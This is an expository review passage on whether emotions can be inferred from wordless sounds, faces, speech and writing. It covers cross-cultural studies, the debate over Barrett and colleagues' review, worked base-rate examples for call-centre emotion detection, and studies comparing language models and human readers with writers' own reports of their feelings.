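People also express emotion through wordless sounds such as sobs and screams, and emotions seem to be easier to recognise in these sounds than in speech. The voice can change more in a sob or a scream because it doesn't have to form words at the same time.

Pell, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Speak or shout?*, compared speech with wordless sounds, such as cries and laughs, by playing the first fifth of a second of a recording, then progressively longer pieces. The 50 listeners, native speakers of Chinese or Arabic, settled on an emotion after an average of 417 milliseconds of a wordless sound, but needed 765 milliseconds of speech in their own language. They were also more accurate with the wordless sounds. The comparison somewhat favours those sounds, because the team set a stricter standard for how well earlier listeners had recognised them.

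Even here, a cue may point to more than one emotion. *The emotional canvas of human screams* reports that listeners associated high-pitched screams with fear and rough ones with either anger or pain. These are again judgments by listeners, who may be wrong about why someone screamed.

Wordless expressions of emotion also vary between cultures. In *The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage*, Sauter (2013) had 30 Dutch students listen to Dutch, British and Namibian sounds of triumph, relief, amusement and sensual pleasure. They recognised the Dutch and British sounds about equally well and the Namibian ones less well. They could not tell where the sounds came from, so they were probably not just trying harder with people from their own culture. In a second experiment, Sauter told listeners, sometimes falsely, that sounds were Dutch or foreign. Their accuracy depended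 on where the sounds really came from, not on what they had been told, which suggests that the sounds themselves differ between cultures.

The sharpest dispute concerns the Himba, a people of northern Namibia, some of whom live in remote villages with little exposure to Western culture. In 2010 Sauter and other colleagues told Himba listeners short stories about emotional events and had them choose which of two sounds fitted each story. They matched Western sounds of anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and amusement to the right stories, and English listeners did the same with Himba sounds. Each group recognised most other positive emotions only in sounds made by its own members.

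Maria Gendron and colleagues got a different result in 2014 when they asked Himba listeners to describe Western sounds in their own words. The listeners rarely named the expected emotion, though they tended to distinguish pleasant sounds from unpleasant ones. In a second test, which used stories, they chose the correct sound only when the wrong one differed from it in valence. The team concluded that the Himba listeners heard valence and, to some extent, arousal in the sounds, but not particular emotions.

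Sauter's team replied in 2015 with a new analysis of its original data. Himba listeners had chosen the right sound even when both sounds were unpleasant, so valence could not explain their success. Gendron's team answered that those listeners first had to explain how the person in each story felt. This could have taught them which distinction to listen for.

The dispute resembles the one over forced choice with photographs of faces. Giving listeners a story and two sounds to choose between makes the task easier, and may suggest fear to someone who would not have thought of it unprompted. Asking listeners to describe the sounds may miss differences that they hear but can't readily name. Both teams' results support the claim that Himba listeners can tell pleasant from unpleasant sounds, but the evidence that they hear fear as distinct from anger depends much more on how the researchers ask.

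## Why do many psychologists doubt that feeling can be inferred from expression?

The Himba experiments tested whether listeners in different cultures hear the same emotion in a sound, not whether the person who made the sound felt it. A company that wants to know which of its callers are angry has to infer feeling from expression, and many psychologists think the link between the two is too weak to rely on. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for this view.

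Their review concerns faces, mentions the voice only in passing and doesn't examine writing. They dispute what they call the "common view", that people show each of Ekman's six emotions with its own facial expression, so anyone who sees the face can tell the emotion. Few specialists hold such a strict view. Keltner and another basic emotion theorist wrote in 2017 that no set of facial movements or vocal cues matches an emotion one to one. But companies were already selling products based on the strict version. Microsoft, for example, said the emotions its software detected were "universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Two of the review's five authors had used posed photographs in their own earlier experiments, an approach they now call flawed.

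### Four conditions

Someone who concludes from a scowl that a person is angry is reasoning from an effect back to its cause, which psychologists call a reverse inference. The conclusion can be wrong because people also scowl when they are concentrating or confused. Barrett and colleagues list four conditions that justify such an inference. The European Union's AI Act later listed failures to meet the first three as shortcomings of emotion recognition. The last column below applies the conditions to the voice.

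| Condition | What it requires | How a sharp tone of voice might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | People usually show the sign when they have the emotion | Many angry callers go quiet |
| Specificity | People rarely show the sign otherwise | Callers also speak sharply when they are in a hurry |
| Generalisability | The first two hold across studies, situations and cultures | The pattern holds for actors but not for callers |
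| Validity | Other evidence shows that the person has the emotion | Researchers assumed the callers were angry because they sounded angry |

The team judged reliability and specificity by thresholds adapted from earlier research. A rate of 70% to 90% counts as strong support for the common view, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. These thresholds are conventions for judging a theory and don't establish what error rate is acceptable for a company.

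Validity is the hardest condition to meet because no bodily measurement can settle whether a person is angry. Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, can go up, go down or stay the same in anger, and it also rises in other emotions. Researchers usually ask the person, ask observers, or assume that a certain event makes people angry.

This problem affects the critics' evidence too. Suppose that only 70% of the people a study counted as angry were angry, and that the others never scowled. If 31% of the angry people scowled, the study would report a scowling rate of 22%. Such errors could make expressions look less reliable than they are, though even 31% would be weak support for inferring feeling from expression.

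### How often do angry people scowl?

The review's main figures come from a 2018 meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, which combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes. The rate ranged from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion, so even the emotion with the highest rate usually occurred without the expected face. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31, which means that one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other (0.31² ≈ 0.10).

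A study of children at home suggests that the face may be a poor guide to anger. Researchers filmed families for four days and picked out situations likely to make a child angry, such as a quarrel with a sibling or a parent's refusal. The children raised their voices 42% of the time, whined 21% of the time and scowled 16.2% of the time. The researchers reasoned that children use what works, and that parents can ignore a scowl more easily than a whine.

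Babies' faces match the predictions even less well. When researchers held one-year-olds' arms to make them angry, 24% made the face proposed for anger and 54% the one proposed for surprise. When a masked stranger approached, 13% made the fear face and 37% the joy face. Some of the babies may have enjoyed the mask, and since they couldn't say what they felt, the researchers couldn't tell whether the babies' faces were misleading or their own guess about the emotion was wrong.

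There is much less evidence on specificity. Most studies never reported how often people made a face without having the emotion, so Barrett and colleagues list the specificity of adults' expressions as unknown. One of their counterexamples is the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is supposed to show real happiness. People can produce it on purpose, and they often use it to show friendliness or submission.

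There was even less evidence on generalisability. The team found no study that measured people's spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in a small, remote society. Researchers had mostly shown people in such societies photographs of faces and asked what they saw. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, for instance, saw the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western researchers associate with fear as threatening.

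Barrett and colleagues accept that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they conclude that angry people scowl too rarely, and that people scowl for too many other reasons, to justify calling a scowl "the" expression of anger.

### From "angry people do this" to "this means anger"

Even a sign that is six times as common in anger as at other times can be wrong more often than right. Suppose callers use a sharp tone in 30% of angry moments and 5% of other moments. The probability that a sharp caller is angry also depends on how common anger is:

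P(anger | sharp tone) = P(sharp tone | anger) × P(anger) / P(sharp tone)

The table works this out for 10,000 moments on two phone lines, one for bookings and one for complaints.

| | Bookings: anger in 5% of moments | Complaints: anger in 20% of moments |
|---|---|---|
| Angry moments | 500 | 2,000 |
| Angry moments with a sharp tone | 150 | 600 |
| Other moments with a sharp tone | 475 | 400 |
| All moments with a sharp tone | 625 | 1,000 |
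| **Share of sharp moments that are angry** | **24%** | **60%** |

Callers express anger in the same way on both lines, but the sign is weaker evidence of anger on the bookings line. Calm moments are so common there that the 5% showing the sign outnumber the 30% of angry moments that show it. If a company tested its software on complaints and then moved it to bookings, the share of "angry" labels that were wrong would rise from 40% to 76%.

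These two probabilities are easy to confuse. In one diagram, Barrett and colleagues define "positive predictive value" as the probability that an angry person scowls, which is the 30% figure, although the term usually refers to the 24% figure.

On the bookings line, specificity matters more than reliability. If twice as many angry callers used a sharp tone (60%), the probability that a sharp tone indicates anger would rise from 24% to 39%. If the share of other moments with a sharp tone fell from 5% to 1%, it would rise to 61%. Most studies of faces did not report specificity, so nobody can use their average of 22% to calculate the probability that a scowling person is angry.

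Whether 24% is good enough depends on the use. A supervisor who can listen to only a few recordings would find almost five times as many angry moments by choosing sharp ones as by choosing at random. But a customer record that marked every sharp caller as angry would be wrong about three times out of four and would miss 70% of the angry moments.

### Which parts carry over to voice and text?

The four conditions and the calculation apply to any sign of emotion, but the figures apply only to faces. *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions*, an essay republished by Pocket, claims that the voice, physiology and brain activity vary just as much. The 2019 review doesn't establish this for the voice, because it didn't survey research on the voice.

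The voice may well be more reliable than the face. In the study of families, children raised their voices more than twice as often as they scowled. Specificity looks like the bigger problem, because children also shout when excited, and acoustic research has linked the voice more consistently to arousal than to particular emotions. Most speech datasets also have a validity problem, because their labels come from listeners or from instructions to actors.

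Text differs from faces more than speech does, because writers can name the emotion. "I'm furious about this refund" is probably more specific to anger than a scowl is, although a calm customer might write it to get a faster answer. Such a statement is a less reliable sign than a scowl, since many angry people never name their anger. Writers can also delete a sentence before anyone reads it, whereas strong emotion can change a speaker's voice against their will.

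### Constructed emotion

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, the review's first author, has a theory that would explain why the links are weak. In her theory of constructed emotion, fear and anger are not fixed programs that events switch on. The brain puts each episode together from simpler parts, as *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding of emotion* (2024) explains:

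1. The brain senses the state of the body, which feels more or less pleasant and more or less activated.
2. It uses past experience and the situation to predict what is about to happen.
3. It interprets the state with an emotion concept the person has learned. Someone who expects to meet a bear, and expects it to go badly, experiences the state as fear.

On this theory, "anger" names many different events, and what people do when angry depends on what they want. A man who is angry with his boss may scowl to make her back down, smile to keep his job, or sit still. None of these is the true expression of anger. Many basic emotion theorists would instead say that the smile hides the natural expression, which the man holds back because of a social rule.

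The theory of constructed emotion fits the variation well, but it would fit almost any amount of variation, including an average of 50% instead of 22%. The low figure is therefore better evidence against the common view than for constructed emotion. According to the 2024 paper, researchers also still don't understand how the brain would construct emotions.

### Displays as social signals

The psychologist Alan Fridlund explains the weak link between expression and feeling differently. In his behavioural ecology view, people use their faces to influence others. They scowl to warn someone off and smile to invite them closer, whatever they feel. Expressions should therefore depend more on who is watching than on the emotion.

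Sports victories are a good test, because winners are usually happy and have little reason to hide it. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 showed a Duchenne smile. Interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did. Olympic medallists smiled when they faced the crowd from the podium, but not while they waited behind it.

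These results show that an audience matters, but they don't rule out a role for feeling. A winner may need both joy and an audience to smile, and a loser in front of the same crowd would probably smile less. People also smile at books when they are alone. Fridlund's supporters can answer that a reader imagines company, but that answer makes the theory harder to test.

Some researchers who believe that emotions evolved have also stopped expecting each to have its own facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* (2026) argues that people evolved to show an emotion when the benefits outweighed the costs. A parent benefits from showing a child fear of a dangerous animal, for example, whereas jealousy, envy and regret appear to have no distinctive facial expression. *The Challenge of "Defining" Emotions* (2025) points out that people can grimace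 or smile without having an emotion, and can have an emotion without doing either. A neutral face or voice is therefore poor evidence that someone feels nothing.

If Fridlund is right, a caller may speak sharply to demand action, whether they are calm or angry. Software that detected the demand could still be useful to a call centre, but it would be wrong to report the demand as a feeling.

### Are six faces the wrong target?

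Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied to the review in the same journal. In *Mapping the Passions* (2019), they argued that six fixed expressions are not a fair test of how much expressions can reveal. They proposed a richer description that includes dozens of emotions, which blend into one another, and signals from the face, body and voice.

Cowen's dissertation of the same title explains how the usual experiments can miss a real link between feeling and expression. If researchers expect public speaking to cause fear, they count a speaker who feels embarrassed and smiles awkwardly as someone whose face didn't match the emotion. People may also express an emotion with a posture, a glance or a sigh that nobody recorded. Forcing observers to choose one word also hides agreement. If one sees 55% anger and 45% sadness and another sees the reverse, they have almost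 the same impression but give different answers. According to Cowen, neither Ekman's six emotions nor valence and arousal capture more than 30% of the variation in the feelings people reliably report and the expressions they reliably recognise.

The point about embarrassment is a strong objection to studies in which researchers assumed people's emotions from the event, but a weaker one to studies in which they asked people how they felt, as the judo researchers did. The point about other signals is convincing because the children shouted much more often than they scowled.

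Listing more expressions for an emotion doesn't necessarily make any of them more specific to it. Suppose anger has five expressions that never occur together, each in 15% of angry moments and 5% of others. Together they cover 75% of angry moments, but also 25% of the others. If anger is present in 5% of moments, a person showing any of the five has a 14% chance of being angry, the same as if only one expression were counted. Finer descriptions help only if they separate cases that look alike, such as an angry scowl and a puzzled one.

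*Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a theory in which parts of an expression come directly from appraisals, the person's judgments of the event. According to the theory, observers infer these judgments first and then the emotion. If this is correct, an observer might be able to tell from a face that someone has met an obstacle, but not whether they feel angry or determined. Software that targeted appraisals could then give useful partial information, though not the single emotion word that most products return.

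### What do the newer studies of faces measure?

Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers have confused three questions: how people produce expressions, how accurately others judge the emotion behind them, and how others respond to the expression itself. Researchers can use posed photographs to study how people respond to an expression, but not how accurately they judge the emotion behind it, because the person posing may feel nothing.

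Much of the evidence that faces convey more than pleasant or unpleasant states concerns the emotions viewers perceive. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), for example, reports that 21 of 28 kinds of facial expression had highly similar meanings across cultures. But viewers around the world could share a mistaken belief about what a face reveals.

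*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) is more relevant because it includes people's own reports of their feelings. It analysed 45,231 recordings of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to videos, and used a neural network to identify at least 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished the feelings people reported. The network accurately predicted the average reaction to each video, although individual reactions varied widely.

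Both sides can cite this result. Faces evidently carry information about more than six feelings, as Cowen and his colleagues had argued. But averaging over many viewers cancels out individual habits, such as one person's blank face and another's nervous laugh. A film studio could use the average to find out whether a scene amuses people, but a teacher who wants to know whether one pupil is bored would need accurate predictions for individuals, which the study doesn't provide.

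The two camps still disagree about emotion itself. In a paper abstract on Hume AI's website, Keltner, Jeffrey Brooks and Cowen reject both sharp boundaries between emotions and the constructivist view that emotions reduce to a few dimensions. Cowen founded the company, which sells measurements based on this kind of research. *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life* (2024), however, found that a few dimensions described people's experiences well. Resolving this disagreement would not settle whether expressions reveal feelings, since people could have many distinct emotions and show few of them.

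### Does context solve the problem?

Someone with a furrowed brow and narrowed eyes may be angry, or may be trying to read a menu without glasses. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI* gives this example in its account of a 2021 study by Barrett and colleagues at other institutions. The study used 604 photographs of professional actors performing detailed scenarios, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a driver backs a Porsche into his motorcycle.

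*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states in photographs* reports a study of photographs in which actors portrayed written scenarios. Separate groups of volunteers rated the scenarios, the faces, or both together for 13 emotions. When volunteers saw a face with its scenario, their ratings depended mainly on the scenario. The actors' facial movements also varied widely for the same emotion, and only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions.

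This is good evidence that people use context, but the comparison favours context because a scenario can tell the whole story, while a still photograph leaves out movement and sound. *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception* (2025) notes continuing evidence that faces strongly influence what people perceive, and that newer versions of basic emotion theory also allow for context. Part of the dispute now is whether context adjusts the meaning of a face or supplies most of it.

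The actor study also can't show that context makes judgments more accurate, because it had no reports of what anyone felt. Context can also mislead, as it probably did when readers assumed that the proud organiser of an aunt's funeral was sad.

Context can still help a great deal if used carefully, because it changes how likely an emotion was before the expression is considered. If a company has just charged a caller twice, the chance that the caller is angry might be 20% instead of 5%. The same sharp tone would then indicate anger 60% of the time instead of 24%.

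### Combining weak signs

Several weak signs can together support an inference about emotion, even though, as critics of the common view often point out, no expression is unique to one emotion. A sharp tone is six times as common in angry moments as in others (30% against 5%), so hearing one multiplies the odds of anger by six. On the bookings line, the odds of anger start at 1 to 19. Suppose that interrupting and swearing are also each six times as common in anger.

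| Signs observed | Odds of anger | Probability of anger |
|---|---|---|
| None yet considered | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Sharp tone | 6 to 19 | 24% |
| Sharp tone and interrupting | 36 to 19 | 65% |
| Sharp tone, interrupting and swearing | 216 to 19 | 92% |

The calculation assumes that the signs are independent once we know whether the caller is angry, but real signs often aren't. A caller in a hurry may both speak sharply and interrupt, so the second sign adds less evidence than the table shows. If the two always occurred together, the probability would stay at 24%.

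Barrett and colleagues accept that even weak signs may help in combination, and they recommend recording posture, tone of voice, bodily changes and the surroundings along with the face. *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* (Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori, 2023) also recommends studying the whole body in context. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much anyone can infer with current methods, since showing that signs could add up doesn't prove that they do.

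Barrett and colleagues also suggest analysing each person separately. A sharp tone may mean more from someone who is usually gentle than from someone who always speaks sharply. To do this, researchers would have to record the same person in many situations and repeatedly ask how they felt. A call centre has no such history for a first-time caller, so its software has to rely on how other people sound when they are angry.

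## Can a reader, human or machine, tell what a writer felt?

The doubts about faces apply to writing only if readers misjudge writers, which researchers can test by asking the writers what they felt. Li and colleagues had 123 Americans upload 729 of their own social media posts and label them with the 27 GoEmotions categories or "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these. Five 2024-generation language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

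Neither people nor models came close to the writers' own answers. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The table gives averages over all the emotions, based on a majority vote within each group.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1, 28 categories | F1, 7 merged groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Readers similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
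| Other readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The models' advantage over similar readers in the 28 categories comes entirely from recall. They named more emotions and almost never answered "neutral" (0.1% of posts, against 6.3% for the authors). The voting rule probably widened the gap. If three strangers answer "joy", "excitement" and "love" for a happy post, no word gets two votes and the post gets no label. The models agreed with one another more, so they lost fewer answers this way.

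Merging the categories raised F1, but it stayed near or below 0.5, and some of the rise comes from having fewer wrong categories to choose from. If readers were only confusing near-synonyms, merging should have removed most of their errors, so they must often have chosen a different kind of emotion from the author's.

Li and colleagues scored readers one by one and found that those similar to the author did only slightly better, averaging 0.30 against 0.28 for the others. Adding the author's age, gender and race to the models' instructions produced a statistically significant change in F1, but the median stayed at about 0.4. A company would gain little from collecting such personal data to infer what writers feel.

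These scores don't directly measure how well readers detect feelings, because the survey asked authors which emotions their posts *expressed*. The authors' answers also contain errors. The researchers judged that the labels for 9.2% of the posts had no reasonable basis in the text, but kept them because an author may know something that the post doesn't show. One author chose love, excitement and optimism for a post that introduced a pet dove by name and species and included a smiley, and a stranger would be unlikely to guess all three.

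### Readers agree with one another more than with the writer

Bagdon and colleagues had three readers label 1,440 posts with the main emotion each writer had expressed, chosen from a list of six. They also trained a model on the writers' own labels for 5,760 other posts. The table compares the readers' and the model's F1 scores.

| Emotion | One reader against another | Reader against author | Model against author |
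|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Sadness | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Fear | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Disgust | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Surprise | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| **Average** | **0.57** | **0.47** | **0.51** |

Joy has the largest gap between the first two columns. Readers largely agreed on which posts were joyful, but the writers often had another emotion in mind. A majority vote raised the readers' average only to 0.48. The model did better than individual readers, but its lead over the majority vote could be due to chance.

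The gap was wider in a staged customer-service study. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 Dutch speakers, mostly students, played customers in written chats with what they believed was a chatbot. A student worker typed the replies and steered some chats towards a bad ending. The participants later labelled their own messages from their first chat, and three observers labelled the same messages. Agreement (alpha) was 0.61 among the observers, but only about 0.21 between the observers and the participants.

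Observers can agree with one another about an emotion and still disagree with the person who wrote the message. They agreed almost perfectly on gratitude (an alpha of 0.96), yet of the messages that either observers or participants labelled as gratitude, only 28% were given that label by both. Customers type "thank you" out of politeness, and the observers were probably labelling the phrase. The overlap was 23% for anger and 41% for neutral messages, the highest of any category. When participants reported relief, observers often saw gratitude. Relief, fear and admiration mostly appeared only in the participants' own labels, while 91% of the "desire" labels came from observers alone, perhaps because someone who writes that they want a refund doesn't think of wanting as an emotion.

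The alpha of 0.21 therefore partly reflects different uses of the words. Only the observers had training. The participants also finished all twelve chats, which took about an hour and a half, before labelling the first, so some may have forgotten how they felt. Their problems with airlines and phone companies were invented, so they may not have felt much, and real customers could be easier or harder to read.

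### What the reader doesn't know

One writer in Bagdon and colleagues' study posted a picture in memory of a mother who had died. One reader guessed that someone had died and chose sadness. Another saw a son with his mother, and a third thought the man had done something to make the woman proud. Both of them chose joy, which is a reasonable reading of a family photograph for someone who doesn't know about the death.

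Such misunderstandings seem to explain many of the errors. The team asked writers and readers to describe the event behind each post and used software to measure how similar the descriptions were. Readers' F1 was 0.34 in the quarter of cases with the least similar descriptions and 0.61 in the quarter with the most similar. Posts that make the event clear may also make the emotion clear, so this comparison can't separate the two. In a more direct test, the team trained and tested its model on the writers' descriptions of the events instead of the posts, with the target emotion words removed, and F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.60.

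In 78% of the cases where readers chose the wrong main emotion, they gave no sign of seeing the author's emotion in the post, even as a weaker one.

Readers and the model both did worse on the roughly one post in ten whose author had mainly felt one emotion and expressed another. F1 was 0.25 lower than on the full test set for readers and 0.21 lower for the model. But answers were scored against the expressed emotion, so a reader who recognized the author's disappointment behind a cheerful post would have been marked wrong. The drop therefore doesn't show how often people detect a hidden feeling.

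### Have newer models improved?

Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, come closer to testing felt emotion. They collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events from people in the United States and Britain, who then reported their own emotions. For 500 of the accounts, five other people read each one and labelled the writer's emotions, and the team tested six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

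Both models scored higher than the average reader on negative emotions, with F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.64 against 0.56. Readers scored higher on positive emotions, with 0.62 against 0.56 for GPT-5.2 and 0.49 for Claude. The models often missed hope, gratitude and inspiration. These figures are averages of the F1 scores for each story. When F1 is calculated from all the labels together, Claude scores slightly higher than the readers on positive emotions (0.54 against 0.53), so the readers' lead depends on the method. The models also estimated the strength of people's feelings more accurately than readers did.

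The scores are higher than those in Li and colleagues' study, but that is weak evidence of progress between 2024 and 2026. Someone who describes an important event at a researcher's request gives the reader far more information about their feelings than someone who posts a picture of a dove.

Sun and colleagues also had the models first infer how the writer had judged the event, such as who was responsible and whether the writer had any control. This made the models worse at naming negative emotions, perhaps because their explanations tended to exaggerate the emotion. F1 fell by 0.10 for GPT-5.2 and by 0.055 for Claude. The models estimated the strength of the emotions better when they were given the writer's own ratings of these judgments.

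Researchers can also find the writer's own answer in the text. For *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own emotion, such as "afraid". They hid the emotion word and asked 14 language models to supply it. The models seldom found the exact word, though some did better at identifying the basic emotions behind it. Exact matching is a harsh test, since "scared" is a good guess for "afraid". An advantage of the method is that writers choose their labels freely, at the time of writing. But it covers only people who name their feelings, and hiding the word removes the best clue an ordinary reader would have.

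### Emotion words in stories and conversations

Some researchers count emotion words instead of asking readers to judge the text. Munin and colleagues compared several dictionary-based valence scores with people's own ratings of how positive or negative they had felt.

| Material | Texts | When people rated their feelings | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written stories about rejecting someone | 602 | From memory, sometimes long afterwards | 0.07 to 0.20 |
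| Spoken stories about very good or bad events | 193 | While watching their own recording | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| First video conversation with a stranger | 1,455 | Straight after, about the whole conversation | −0.13 to 0.02 |
| Further conversations with strangers | 1,856 | Straight after, about the whole conversation | −0.08 to 0.04 |

The same kind of software therefore gives a fairly good indication of feeling in one setting and none in another. No link between words and feelings found in one set of conversations appeared in the other, and using ratings from just before or just after the conversation did not improve the results. The choice of dictionary made little difference. For the spoken stories, the scores correlated slightly more strongly with observers' ratings (0.55 to 0.73) than with the speakers' own.

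### Why the results differ so much

The topic limits how much people's feelings can vary. Most people who describe rejecting someone felt somewhat bad about it, so the software has to detect small differences between similar stories. With the spoken stories, it only has to distinguish some of the best days of people's lives from some of the worst.

This can greatly affect a correlation. Suppose feelings and word scores correlate at 0.6, so that feelings account for 36% of the variation in the scores (0.6²) and other things, such as vocabulary, account for 64%. Now take a group whose feelings vary only a quarter as much. The contribution from feelings shrinks to a sixteenth, or 2.25, while the other 64 stays the same. Feelings then account for 2.25 / 66.25 ≈ 3.4% of the variation, and the correlation is √0.034 ≈ 0.18. It has fallen from the range for the spoken stories to the range for the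 rejection stories, even though a given change in feeling still changes the word scores by the same amount.

What people express also depends on the prompt. People asked for an emotional story talk about their emotions, while strangers getting to know each other talk about jobs and pets and try to be pleasant. Emotional words may also describe someone else's feelings. A story about rejection can be full of sad words because the other person was heartbroken.

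The timing of the self-report may matter just as much. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared observers' ratings with speakers' own in two collections of recordings. The CCC for valence was only 0.30 when people had rated themselves straight after speaking, but 0.78 when actors had rated themselves while watching their recordings. People who watch themselves see the same evidence as an observer and may partly judge their feelings from it. Munin and colleagues' storytellers also watched their recordings, which may have raised their correlations. Acting could explain some of the difference between El-Tawil and colleagues' two collections, since actors try to make emotions visible. When a single rating has to sum up a half-hour conversation, people tend to give too much weight to its most intense moment and its end.

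El-Tawil and colleagues also had a language model rate how much each monologue mattered personally to the speaker. The same model's estimates of valence matched the speakers' reports with a CCC of 0.8 for the monologues with the highest rating, but the CCC was near zero for those with low ratings. This suggests that people's words reveal more when the subject matters to them. But important subjects may also produce more extreme feelings, both good and bad, and that wider range would by itself raise the CCC.

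Sarcasm probably affects posts more than stories told to researchers. Li and colleagues give the example "I love morning classes", which can express joy or annoyance. A dictionary counts "love" as positive either way, and a stranger doesn't know whether the writer likes mornings.

Researchers also see only what people choose to share. Bagdon and colleagues filled their quota of joyful posts within days but needed months for anger, fear and disgust. People who hide a feeling from their friends probably won't give researchers a post about it. Of the spoken stories recorded, the dataset includes only those with a clear emotional narrative, so the correlations of 0.51 to 0.64 would probably be lower for an unselected set.

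Finally, a correlation between people can differ from one within a person over time. Suppose Ana's messages score 8 for positive words on a day when her mood is 6, and 7 when her mood is 4. Ben's score 5 when his mood is 8, and 4 when it is 6. Both write more positively on better days, but Ana sounds more cheerful than Ben although she feels worse on average. Comparing the two would suggest that positive words are a sign of low mood. The first conversations with strangers test only differences between people. The spoken stories mix both kinds of difference, because 49 people told the 193 stories. An app that tracks one patient's mood from day to day relies on the correlation within a person, which none of these studies measures separately.

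## Does everyday speech reveal what the speaker feels?

Researchers can use a phone to ask people how they feel and record them speaking a moment later. They can then compare everyday speech with the speaker's own report instead of an actor's instructions or a listener's opinion. In *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026) did this with 934 psychology students in Texas.

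An app prompted the students three times a day for three weeks in 2018 to rate how content and how sad they felt, each from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very much). They also rated their energy from 0 to 4, which the researchers used as a measure of arousal. They then recorded a short description of their situation, thoughts and feelings. After the researchers discarded very short clips and those with more than one speaker, 12,285 recordings remained, averaging 25 seconds of speech.

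The researchers trained simple statistical models on some students and tested them on others, so a model couldn't do well just by learning how a particular student usually sounds. The table gives the correlations between the models' predictions and the students' own ratings.

| What the model used | Contentment | Arousal | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings (vectors for the meaning of the transcript) | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
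| Speech embeddings (vectors computed from the sound) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Word counts in 99 categories | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 88 standard acoustic features, such as pitch and loudness | 0.15 | 0.11 | No usable result |
| All of these | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Most of the useful information was in the words. Adding everything else to the text embeddings raised the correlations by only 0.01 to 0.03. Speech embeddings did nearly as well as text, but they also capture some of what the speaker says, so this isn't good evidence that tone of voice reveals feelings. The acoustic models predicted practically the same sadness score for everyone. Students rarely reported much sadness (0.49 on average), so the models had few examples of strong sadness to learn from.

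### What a correlation of 0.37 allows

The best model accounted for roughly a seventh of the variation in contentment (0.37 squared is about 0.14). Its predictions are informative, but much more useful for groups than for individuals.

The students' average contentment was 1.65, with a standard deviation of 0.86. Guessing 1.65 for every recording would give a typical error of 0.86. If we treat 0.37 as an ordinary correlation, a well-calibrated model would reduce that error to 0.86 × √(1 − 0.37²) ≈ 0.80. Suppose the model scores one student's recording one standard deviation below average, lower than about 84% of the others. The best estimate of her contentment is 1.65 − 0.37 × 0.86 ≈ 1.33. About two-thirds of students with the same prediction would fall between 0.5 and 2.1, so she may well feel "a little bit" content or "quite a bit" content.

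A counselling service might want to find the 100 least content students among 1,000. If contentment and the predictions both followed bell curves, the 100 students with the lowest predictions would include about 25 of the 100 least content, compared with 10 for a random choice. The service would contact about 75 students outside the target group and miss about 75 in it.

Averages are more promising because random errors partly cancel. If the typical error for one recording is 0.80, the typical error for the average of 500 recordings from different students is about 0.80 / √500 ≈ 0.04. A university could perhaps use such averages to compare exam week with an ordinary week. But errors that all go in the same direction don't cancel. If students talk about revision during exams, and the model has learned that such talk goes with low contentment, it will underestimate the contentment of everyone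 who is coping well.

### Why the prompt favours words

The app asked students to describe their feelings aloud just after they had rated them. A student who had chosen "very much" for sadness might then say "I'm really sad today", which nearly repeats the rating. The instructions therefore encouraged words that matched the ratings, but did nothing comparable for tone of voice.

To test how much the models relied on such statements, Koch and colleagues hid 68 explicit emotion terms, including "happy" and "angry", and repeated the analysis. Correlations fell by 0.05 to 0.07 for word counts but only by 0.02 to 0.04 for text embeddings, so the transcripts evidently contained other useful information. For example, students who mentioned tiredness or illness tended to report less energy, and those who used words such as "hope" and "wish" tended to be less content.

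But hiding the emotion words doesn't remove the effect of the prompt. "It feels like a weight has lifted" is still an answer to a question about feelings. A delivery company therefore can't use the experiment to predict what its software would detect in a call about a missing parcel.

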